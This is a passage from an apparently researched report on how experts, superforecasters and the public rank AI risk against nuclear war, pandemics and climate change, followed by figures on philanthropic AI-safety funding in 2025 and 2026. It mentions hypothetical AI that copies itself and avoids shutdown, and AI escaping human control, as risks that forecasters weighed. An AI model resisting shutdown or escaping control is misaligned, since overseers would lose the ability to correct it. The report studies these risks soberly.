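Two specialised panels are harder to fit into a ranking. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk* covers 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters, but their forecasts run only to 2045. A separate Forecasting Research Institute panel on biology put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI language models gained certain capabilities.

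As the biology panel's result suggests, these comparisons are flawed because the categories overlap. If a terrorist started an epidemic with an AI system's help, it could count under either AI or pandemics. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament named biological and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Some LEAP members who gave AI a large share of total risk argued that it was becoming involved in nearly every route to disaster, while others treated the remaining dangers as substantial in their own right. Some of the disagreement about which risk is greatest may come from how people classify these overlapping cases.

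### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are one person's judgement, not survey results. They cover existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, and run to about 2120, so they are only roughly comparable with the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk by 2100.

| Risk | Ord | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
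| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | not asked |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% |

Ord and the superforecasters both put AI first, and they nearly agree on nuclear war. They differ most on engineered pathogens, where Ord's figure is more than 300 times higher. Ord therefore ranks pathogens well above nuclear war, while the superforecasters rank them below it. Ord's broader definition can explain some of his higher figure for AI, since people could permanently lose control of their future without dying out, but how it could explain a 300-fold difference on pathogens is less clear.

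### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys about AI alone can't rank it against nuclear war, but they reach many more people who know the technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest, a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 70% thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it then had, up from 49% in a 2016 survey.

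This is strong support for more safety research, but not for putting AI safety ahead of other causes. The researchers were comparing safety research with its current level, and they didn't have to give up anything else to ask for more. The definition they received was also broad enough to include making AI systems easier to interpret and checking them mathematically, as well as work on existential risk, so a researcher could want more safety research without fearing extinction.

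However, many researchers did take extinction seriously. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because a catastrophe with one specified cause can't be more probable than the same catastrophe with any AI-related cause. Different respondents saw each version, so they had no chance to notice the inconsistency. The timing forecasts depended even more on wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable until 2116.

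Only about 15% of those invited took part. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey, so the true median could be lower. The 70% figure is probably the more reliable of the two main results, because only a very skewed sample could turn a minority into a majority that large.

A more recent study produced far higher numbers, mainly because it set a lower bar for catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody does more to reduce them. According to the University of Queensland (2026), "catastrophic" meant more than one million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A single very bad hurricane can do $100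 billion of damage. LEAP's threshold was a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, and its experts gave AI a chance of 1% or less of reaching it by 2030. The two results are compatible, but a reader who saw only the word "catastrophe" would think the MIT study's experts were at least ten times more alarmed.

The experts in the 2025 study also thought much of the danger could be avoided. They put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 risks, but for only five if people took pragmatic precautions.

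### AI experts and voters on 18 scenarios

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters. Respondents rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios of harm from AI that might happen "within a decade or two". These ranged from lost privacy, discrimination and mass unemployment to terrorist attacks, war between the United States and China, and human extinction.

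Both voters and experts thought existential scenarios much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much worse if they happened. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, and a larger share of them wanted to slow AI development. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, while about 26% of voters and 15% of experts preferred to leave this to technology companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments should balance their efforts across all kinds of AI risk instead of choosing between near-term and long-term ones. The ratings are not enough to determine that balance, because multiplying likelihood by impact may lead to very different priorities than considering likelihood alone.

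The expert sample is weak. The team emailed 8,000 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences and offered each a $50 gift card, and 1.5% agreed to take part. The answer format also worked badly for rare events. Respondents moved a slider in steps of one percentage point, so the smallest nonzero chance of extinction they could give was 1%, more than twice the superforecasters' median for the rest of the century. The ordering of the scenarios is more trustworthy than any percentage from the survey.

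A German-led study supports the finding that experts are less worried about AI than the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public on 71 possible developments. The experts expected more of them to happen, but saw lower risks and greater benefits. In LEAP, however, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 35% for the median member of the public.

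### Leaders in business and government

For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 people from business, government, academia, international organisations and civil society rated the severity of 33 risks, including climate change and AI. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk.

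The leaders ranked economic conflict between countries as the top risk over the next two years. Over the next ten years, they ranked extreme weather first, followed by biodiversity loss, critical changes to the Earth's natural systems, and misinformation. All four ranked above AI, although misinformation is partly an AI risk.

Much of the contrast with Ord and the tournament comes from the question asked. The Forum defines a global risk as anything that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economy, population or natural resources. Extreme weather is a sensible first choice by that standard, because it already does serious damage every year. Most of the people who ranked it first might not say that it could kill everyone. The Forum also chooses respondents from its own networks, so their answers are best read as the opinion of a well-connected international elite, most of whom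 don't specialise in any of the risks they rate.

### Why experts disagree

More discussion has done little to reduce disagreement among experts. Few participants changed their minds during the 2022 tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, this time only on AI. For eight weeks, 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked on their differences. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

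The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure the spread of opinion among experts in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism suggested the concerned participants. The study is more useful for ruling out explanations of the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause. Both groups also expected similar technology, giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

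The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their views on the next thousand years were much closer, with median estimates of a 40% and 30% chance, respectively, of a set of very bad outcomes from AI. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone would stay difficult even for an advanced AI. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments and to the many species that have died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

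Evidence may narrow the gap, but probably not by much. One of the best test questions the groups could find was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could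 recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are not a random sample, and people don't always state their real reasons in public, but the agreement with the institute's study makes the finding more credible.

General temperament may also affect these estimates. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and pathogens. An expert's percentage for AI therefore partly reflects how dangerous that person finds the world, which is another reason to prefer comparisons where the same people judge several risks.

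People can give a low estimate of the risk from AI and still consider it a priority. Several sceptics in the 2023 project thought the danger from AI was far too high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.

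## How does the public rank AI among threats and political issues?

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when they have to choose among dangers, they put nuclear war, climate change and pandemics ahead of AI, and hardly any call it the country's most important issue. These answers are compatible, because people can worry about a danger without thinking it is the most likely one or the most important political issue. Most of the polls are American, and people in several developing countries are much more hopeful about AI.

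### AI among the likeliest causes of extinction

In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American adults chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. AI and robots, listed as one option, came fifth with 16%, about level with volcanoes and tsunamis (15%) and a little ahead of a religious apocalypse (12%) and the death of the bees (11%).

A list of answers in a survey can suggest ones that people would not have thought of. To avoid this, Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, gave 1,452 British adults three blank spaces to write what they thought most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. They compared the results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which Britons chose up to three causes from a list.

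| Cause | US, from a list (2025) | Britain, from a list (2023) | Britain, blank spaces (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroid | 22% | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 16% | 17% | 9% |

In the last column, "nuclear war" includes other weapons of mass destruction, and "asteroid" includes solar flares and other cosmic events. Many people also wrote simply "war". In total, 75% mentioned some kind of war.

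AI comes last of the five causes in each column, and its share is about half as large when respondents aren't given a list. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids all had larger shares without a list, partly because nearly everyone gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents picked about two causes each. The extra answers should have raised AI's share too, so its lower share is probably due to the missing list. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

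An earlier American survey offers weak evidence that some people are embarrassed to admit they fear AI. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults whether AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and how many other Americans they thought would say so. Only 9% said it was, but on average they guessed that 18% of others would. This may be because people who hide their own fears still attribute them to others, or because people overestimate how worried others are.

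AI got its lowest ranking when people could name only one cause of extinction. In the same survey, 42% chose nuclear war as the most likely cause and 4% chose AI, which also ranked behind climate change, asteroids and pandemics.

All these rankings are from before September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. AI might place higher today.

### How the news changes the ranking

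Threat rankings can change within weeks. In January 2022, 43% of Britons told YouGov that nuclear war was one of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 42% said the same of climate change. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the figure for nuclear war rose to 61%, while the figures for climate change (41%) and the other causes barely changed. Support for government planning for a nuclear war rose by eight points to 87%, with no similar rise for any other threat.

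Some of that change was reasonable, since a war involving a nuclear power makes nuclear war more likely. But the long-run danger from nuclear weapons, which matters more for ranking long-term priorities, surely did not grow by two-fifths in a few weeks. Threat rankings therefore partly reflect recent news. AI's low rank in 2025 is weak evidence that the public has settled on the view that AI is less dangerous than nuclear war, and a jump after an AI accident would be equally weak evidence that it had settled on the view that AI is more dangerous.

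### AI in wider lists of fears

AI ranks higher when pollsters ask about general worries than when they ask about extinction. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports on a 2026 Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than named immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalry. Common fears included losing jobs, losing control of advanced AI and misuse by bad actors, and many respondents described AI taking control.

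The countries differed a good deal on whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media connects this optimism to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunities. American polls are therefore a poor guide to world opinion and probably overstate how worried the world is.

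Fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time in the 2026 edition of Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI harming the political process came third, after corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Both ranked above climate change. AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships ranked lower, but still in the top 25.

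The AI fears in Chapman's top ten are about politics and the economy, not extinction, so they don't show that Americans now rank AI above climate change as a threat to humanity. YouGov found that Americans rank it below climate change. Someone who fears faked campaign videos may have no interest in research on controlling advanced AI. Chapman's survey is good evidence that Americans fear AI, but much weaker evidence that they would put AI safety first.

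### The polls of September 2026

Four American polls asked about AI in September 2026, around the time of the company leaders' calls for a slowdown.

Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

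CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They want companies to slow development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest figure. In a poll taken on 24–27 September, 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When respondents were asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% may therefore be thinking more of terrorists, criminals or hostile governments using AI than of AI that escapes control.

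The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC) polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

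Support for rules is even broader than fear of extinction. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People who doubt that AI could end humanity can still want such standards, just as they want them for aircraft.

### Why so many worry and so few put AI first

People can say they are worried about AI without being less worried about anything else, but they have to choose when asked to rank threats. Two polls from April 2023 show how much this matters. In YouGov's poll, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, while in Rethink Priorities' poll, 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The polls were taken within about two weeks of each other, so a change in opinion can't explain the difference.

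Most of the gap disappears once the other threats are included. In the YouGov poll, 66% of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons, 66% about a world war, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. A person could be concerned about AI and still worry more about these four threats. One respondent in ten was concerned about all nine causes on the list, which included an alien invasion.

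YouGov also asked in that poll how likely each cause was to wipe out humanity. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes by concern but seventh by likelihood, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to do so, compared with 62% for an act of God.

Rethink Priorities points out that respondents who say they are "concerned" about an event may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% could honestly answer "very concerned". When Rethink Priorities asked instead, in 2023, how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, 72% said little or not at all. The share may well be lower now.

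Mentioning a specific danger also seems to increase concern. Before listing any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. More people were concerned about extinction from AI, and far more about extinction from nuclear weapons, although extinction in general includes both. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more probable than the broader event it belongs to. AI researchers were similarly inconsistent when the question specified how AI would cause the catastrophe.

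Quinnipiac University's question was especially easy to agree with because it asked about AI systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, without specifying a date or offering another threat for comparison. The 73% figure is good evidence that most Americans take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't measure how probable they think extinction is or what they would give up to prevent it.

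### How much wording and sampling matter

Apparent support for halting AI can depend on the options a poll offers. *Politico* asked respondents to choose between a pause, on the grounds that AI is already good enough, and continued development. 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47% chose. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Many people who would choose a pause when given two options may prefer something milder.

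AIPI, a policy group that polls voters on AI rules, found a similar shift in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose standards instead. Only 6% wanted to allow data centres without any rules for AI.

Offering a middle answer also has a large effect on survey results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys. In one by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Surveys without a middle answer had a higher share of positive responses, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so the direction of opinion is much more certain than any single percentage.

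How a poll describes AI may also affect its results. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Two months later, a Rethink Priorities poll used a different description and more answer options, and 48% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities could not tell which difference caused the gap.

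Numerical estimates are even less stable. Elsey and Moss cite an American survey in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, changing the answer format also changed such figures greatly, so a percentage quoted as the risk the public sees mostly reflects the format of the question.

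The way pollsters recruit respondents can also distort results. Roser leaves out surveys from opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because some of their results are badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% using a randomly recruited panel. YouGov's American polls use an opt-in panel, although YouGov selects and weights respondents to match the population. In its 2025 poll, 6% of adults under 30 put a zombie apocalypse among the most likely causes of extinction. Some of them were presumably joking, so small percentages from such polls deserve little weight.

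AP-NORC recruits its panel at random and Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, so careless or joking respondents are a smaller worry for their September figures.

### AI as a voting issue

Few voters put AI among the issues that matter most to them. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

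A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. About one in 13 of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with about one in 18 of the rest. The figures are small enough that rounding could account for the difference. Expecting extinction from AI therefore seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter considers AI a top issue.

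Other polls in 2026 gave AI anything from 1% to 35%, depending on how many issues a person could choose.

| How people chose | Poll | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each issue rated separately | AP-NORC, October | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Two top issues | *The Argument*, May–June | 6% | — |
| Biggest and second-biggest issue | Echelon Insights, June | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Single biggest issue | Echelon Insights, June | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
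| Own words | *The Economist* and YouGov, October | No category | Inflation, 22% |

The AP-NORC figures come from a poll of 1,119 adults taken on 8–12 October and reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In the same poll, health care was at 69% and the war with Iran at 64%. Two weeks earlier, AP-NORC had found that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many of those people evidently care about this goal but don't count AI among the main issues in their vote.

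Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) gave voters 16 issues to choose from, and AI got about as many first and second choices as drug abuse and taxes. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters on 10–12 October to describe the country's most important problem in their own words. Too few mentioned AI for it to get its own category, and the "other" category came to only 2%, though the pollsters may have counted answers about AI and jobs under the economy.

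Gallup's October survey had a similar order at the top. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. According to EconoTimes, 47% of registered voters in that survey called the situation in Iran extremely important to their vote, and 30% said the same about data centre construction.

That 30% is high for something so specific, and opposition to data centres may be the most politically effective form of concern about AI so far. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". But a voter can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity prices and have no view on whether AI could escape human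 control. This opposition may slow AI development, as some advocates of AI safety want, even if the voters involved don't rank AI safety highly.

Prices dominated the rest of the campaign. In a Pew survey, 84% of registered voters said the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In another AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten registered voters wanted lower living costs to be among the next Congress's highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same of ending the war (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). On election day, 3 November, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues (PBS News, 2026, *The economy and the state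 of democracy are voters’ top issues*).

The dangers that outrank AI in extinction polls also rank low as political issues. In the Echelon Insights survey, 6% chose the environment and climate change as the biggest or second-biggest issue, hardly more than chose AI. In the *Economist* poll, the environment got 1%, and neither pandemics nor nuclear war had a category. Voters seldom put long-term catastrophic risks of any kind ahead of the cost of groceries, so these rankings are weak evidence of whether the public considers AI safety less important than work on pandemics or nuclear war.

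An issue also can't decide many votes unless the parties differ on it. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on the issue. Voters who fear AI but see no difference between the candidates on it have good reason to vote on something else.

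### Who worries most

Republicans seem more worried about AI than Democrats in some polls and less worried in others, depending on whether the poll limits the number of answers. In YouGov's 2025 poll, where people could choose only three causes of extinction, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for AI. Elsey and Moss suspect the same effect in Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform were the most likely to mention AI and the least worried about the climate.

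When polls don't limit the number of answers, Democrats appear more worried about AI than Republicans. In *Politico*'s poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Still, concern is substantial in both parties, and the gap is small compared with their 44-point gap on climate change as a cause of extinction.

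Polls conflict on whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. General pessimism partly explains this gap, since 30% of the younger group and 13% of the older one thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade from any cause. AP-NORC's September 2026 poll also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But AIPI reported in June 2026 that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters aged 18–34 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. Older people may worry more about AI in general and less about extinction, though that would not explain the AP-NORC result.

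Opinion also differs between people who use AI and people who don't, and the pattern may have reversed since 2023. That year, 63% of those who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In Chapman's 2026 survey, heavy users worried less. The two surveys asked about different fears, which could explain the change. Early users in 2023 may also have been unusually interested in AI and heard more about its dangers, while heavy users now include many people who simply find it useful at work.

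### What changes people's minds

Americans' views of AI have become more negative over several years, but the warnings of September 2026 seem to have changed them little. In 2021, according to Roser, Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who said the reverse by about two to one. By June 2026, before the company leaders called for a slowdown, the ratio was more than five to one. Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share who say this at 63% in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in late September. The comparison is imperfect because 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, an answer hardly anyone gave AP-NORC.

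Quinnipiac's own trend is easier to interpret. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53% in September. The warnings did not have a large effect on answers to this question. They may have had more effect on fear of extinction, which can grow without changing what people expect from AI day to day.

The warnings may have had less effect because of who gave them. In September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of *Politico*'s respondents thought leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products look powerful.

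A small experiment from 2023 also suggests that brief arguments do little. YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support for a pause was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% when critics' objections followed that warning. With only about 330 people per version, differences this small could easily be chance. The experiment tested only a sentence or two of argument, so it can't show what a long conversation or a documentary would do.

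It is harder to tell from polls whether talk of catastrophe persuades people better than talk of jobs and other concrete harms. Rethink Priorities found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good worried about it more in daily life, and that expecting extinction was less strongly linked to worry. The organisation suggests that people can more easily picture losing a job, and perhaps do something about it, than picture the end of humanity. That favours concrete messages if the aim is to make people worry. However, the finding is a correlation, and "more harm than good" may cover every complaint a person has about AI, including extinction. A message about jobs might also win support for protecting workers without winning any for AI safety.

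Direct experience probably changes opinion more than any message does. In *The Argument*'s poll, most voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain, the magazine's director of political data, reports are the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls did not show how much ending the national right to abortion would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022, after which opinion moved quickly. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, fears that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue. The British reaction to the invasion of Ukraine fits that view, although fear prompted by news events may fade as coverage declines.

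## How much money goes to AI safety and to other global risks?

Philanthropists gave AI safety a little over $500 million in 2025 and plan to give about three times as much in 2026. The largest funder spends more than five times as much on AI as on biosecurity, and philanthropic funding to prevent nuclear war is smaller still. Foundations gave about $6 billion to address climate change in 2024, far more than any of these other causes receives.

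These figures cover grants and leave out most of what governments and AI companies spend on safety, which is much harder to trace. They are therefore a better guide to donors' priorities than to the world's total effort.

### The largest funder

The clearest figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a September post about its own grants. The AI column below covers technical safety research, security, and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field).

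| Year | AI | Biosecurity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 to 1 |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion by the end of the year | over $150 million by September | — |

The AI and biosecurity budgets both roughly doubled in 2025, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. The gap in dollars grew from $138 million to $286 million.

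It is too early to work out the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding for 2026, because the AI figure is a forecast for the whole year and the biosecurity figure covers only about eight months. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, they would reach about $225 million by the end of December, and the ratio would be about 4.4 to 1, compared with almost 7 to 1 using the current figures. A few large grants could move it in either direction. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, as much as in the whole of 2025.

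Commitments also exceed annual spending because some grants cover several years. Recent AI grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Together they add about $138 million to commitments but fund only about $58 million of work a year. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is about as large as all biosecurity grants from the first eight months of the year combined.

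Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for tripling its AI budget so quickly. It thinks AI that transforms the economy and society may arrive within a few years, and it expects a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it wants them to grow now so they can use later money well. New donors would be a reason to grow even if nobody had changed their mind about how dangerous AI is, so the tripling is weak evidence that the funder now ranks AI further ahead of other risks. Its biosecurity grants have also more than doubled, and it is increasing its giving to global health and farm animals.

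### Other funders

Coefficient Giving is larger than all the other known funders of AI safety combined. Manifund, a platform where researchers publicly post funding proposals, gives figures for 13 funders as of 1 November in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many of the figures are best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
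| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | outside estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $60m | $200m | a target it has since taken off its website |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m | the upper limit of its plans |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund in Britain and Sweden | not given | $100m | a plan in a job advertisement |
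| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | grants already recommended |
| Lightcone Commons, a new scheme for several donors | $0 | $45m | its own forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | outside estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | mixed |
| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, so the field is becoming somewhat less dependent on one funder.

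Some money is counted twice because several of these organisations fund one another. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own. Manifund doubts that this double counting changes the overall picture, and the figures support that view. The 2026 total would fall by less than 4% if BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund itself and the small Transformative AI Fund were left out entirely.

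Funders may not spend what they plan to, which is a bigger uncertainty. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. Macroscopic's $100 million also covers its other interests, including animal welfare. A more cautious total would count only the $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the $60 million Astralis had raised by August and a lower outside estimate of $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, and would hold Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences at their 2025 levels. That gives about $1.5 billion, still more than two and a half times the 2025 figure.

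The Survival and Flourishing Fund favours AI even more heavily than Coefficient Giving does. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed it since 2019, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, joined him in 2026. About 86% of the money the fund recommended in 2025 was for AI and about 7% was for biosecurity, a ratio of more than 11 to 1. Grantees often do several kinds of work, but those that clearly work mainly on AI account for at least 82% of the money.

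### From $9 million to over $500 million

AI safety received very little funding until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects early estimates of about $9 million in 2017, about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019, and, from Toby Ord, between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. These estimates count different things, so an exact growth rate would mean little, but the difference between $9 million and more than $500 million is too large to be explained by definitions alone.

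The next increase could be much larger. Some future donors hold shares in AI companies, and they can give far more once those shares trade on a stock exchange. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates that $40 billion a year depends on two such listings. That would be more than 20 times the amount expected for AI safety in 2026, and more than twice the highest estimate of what foundations and individuals worldwide gave to limit climate change in 2024. But Coefficient Giving says it is unclear how much money will come, or when. A fall in AI share prices would shrink the sum, and donors might choose other causes.

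### What grant records miss

Coefficient Giving's public grants database greatly understates its AI spending this year. By the autumn the database listed $240.6 million for 2026 in the main AI fund and $46.3 million in a second fund for global catastrophic risks, together less than a third of the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to commit. According to Manifund, the missing grants include the $160 million for Resolution, the $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. These three grants total $240 million, about as much as the database listed for the main AI fund.

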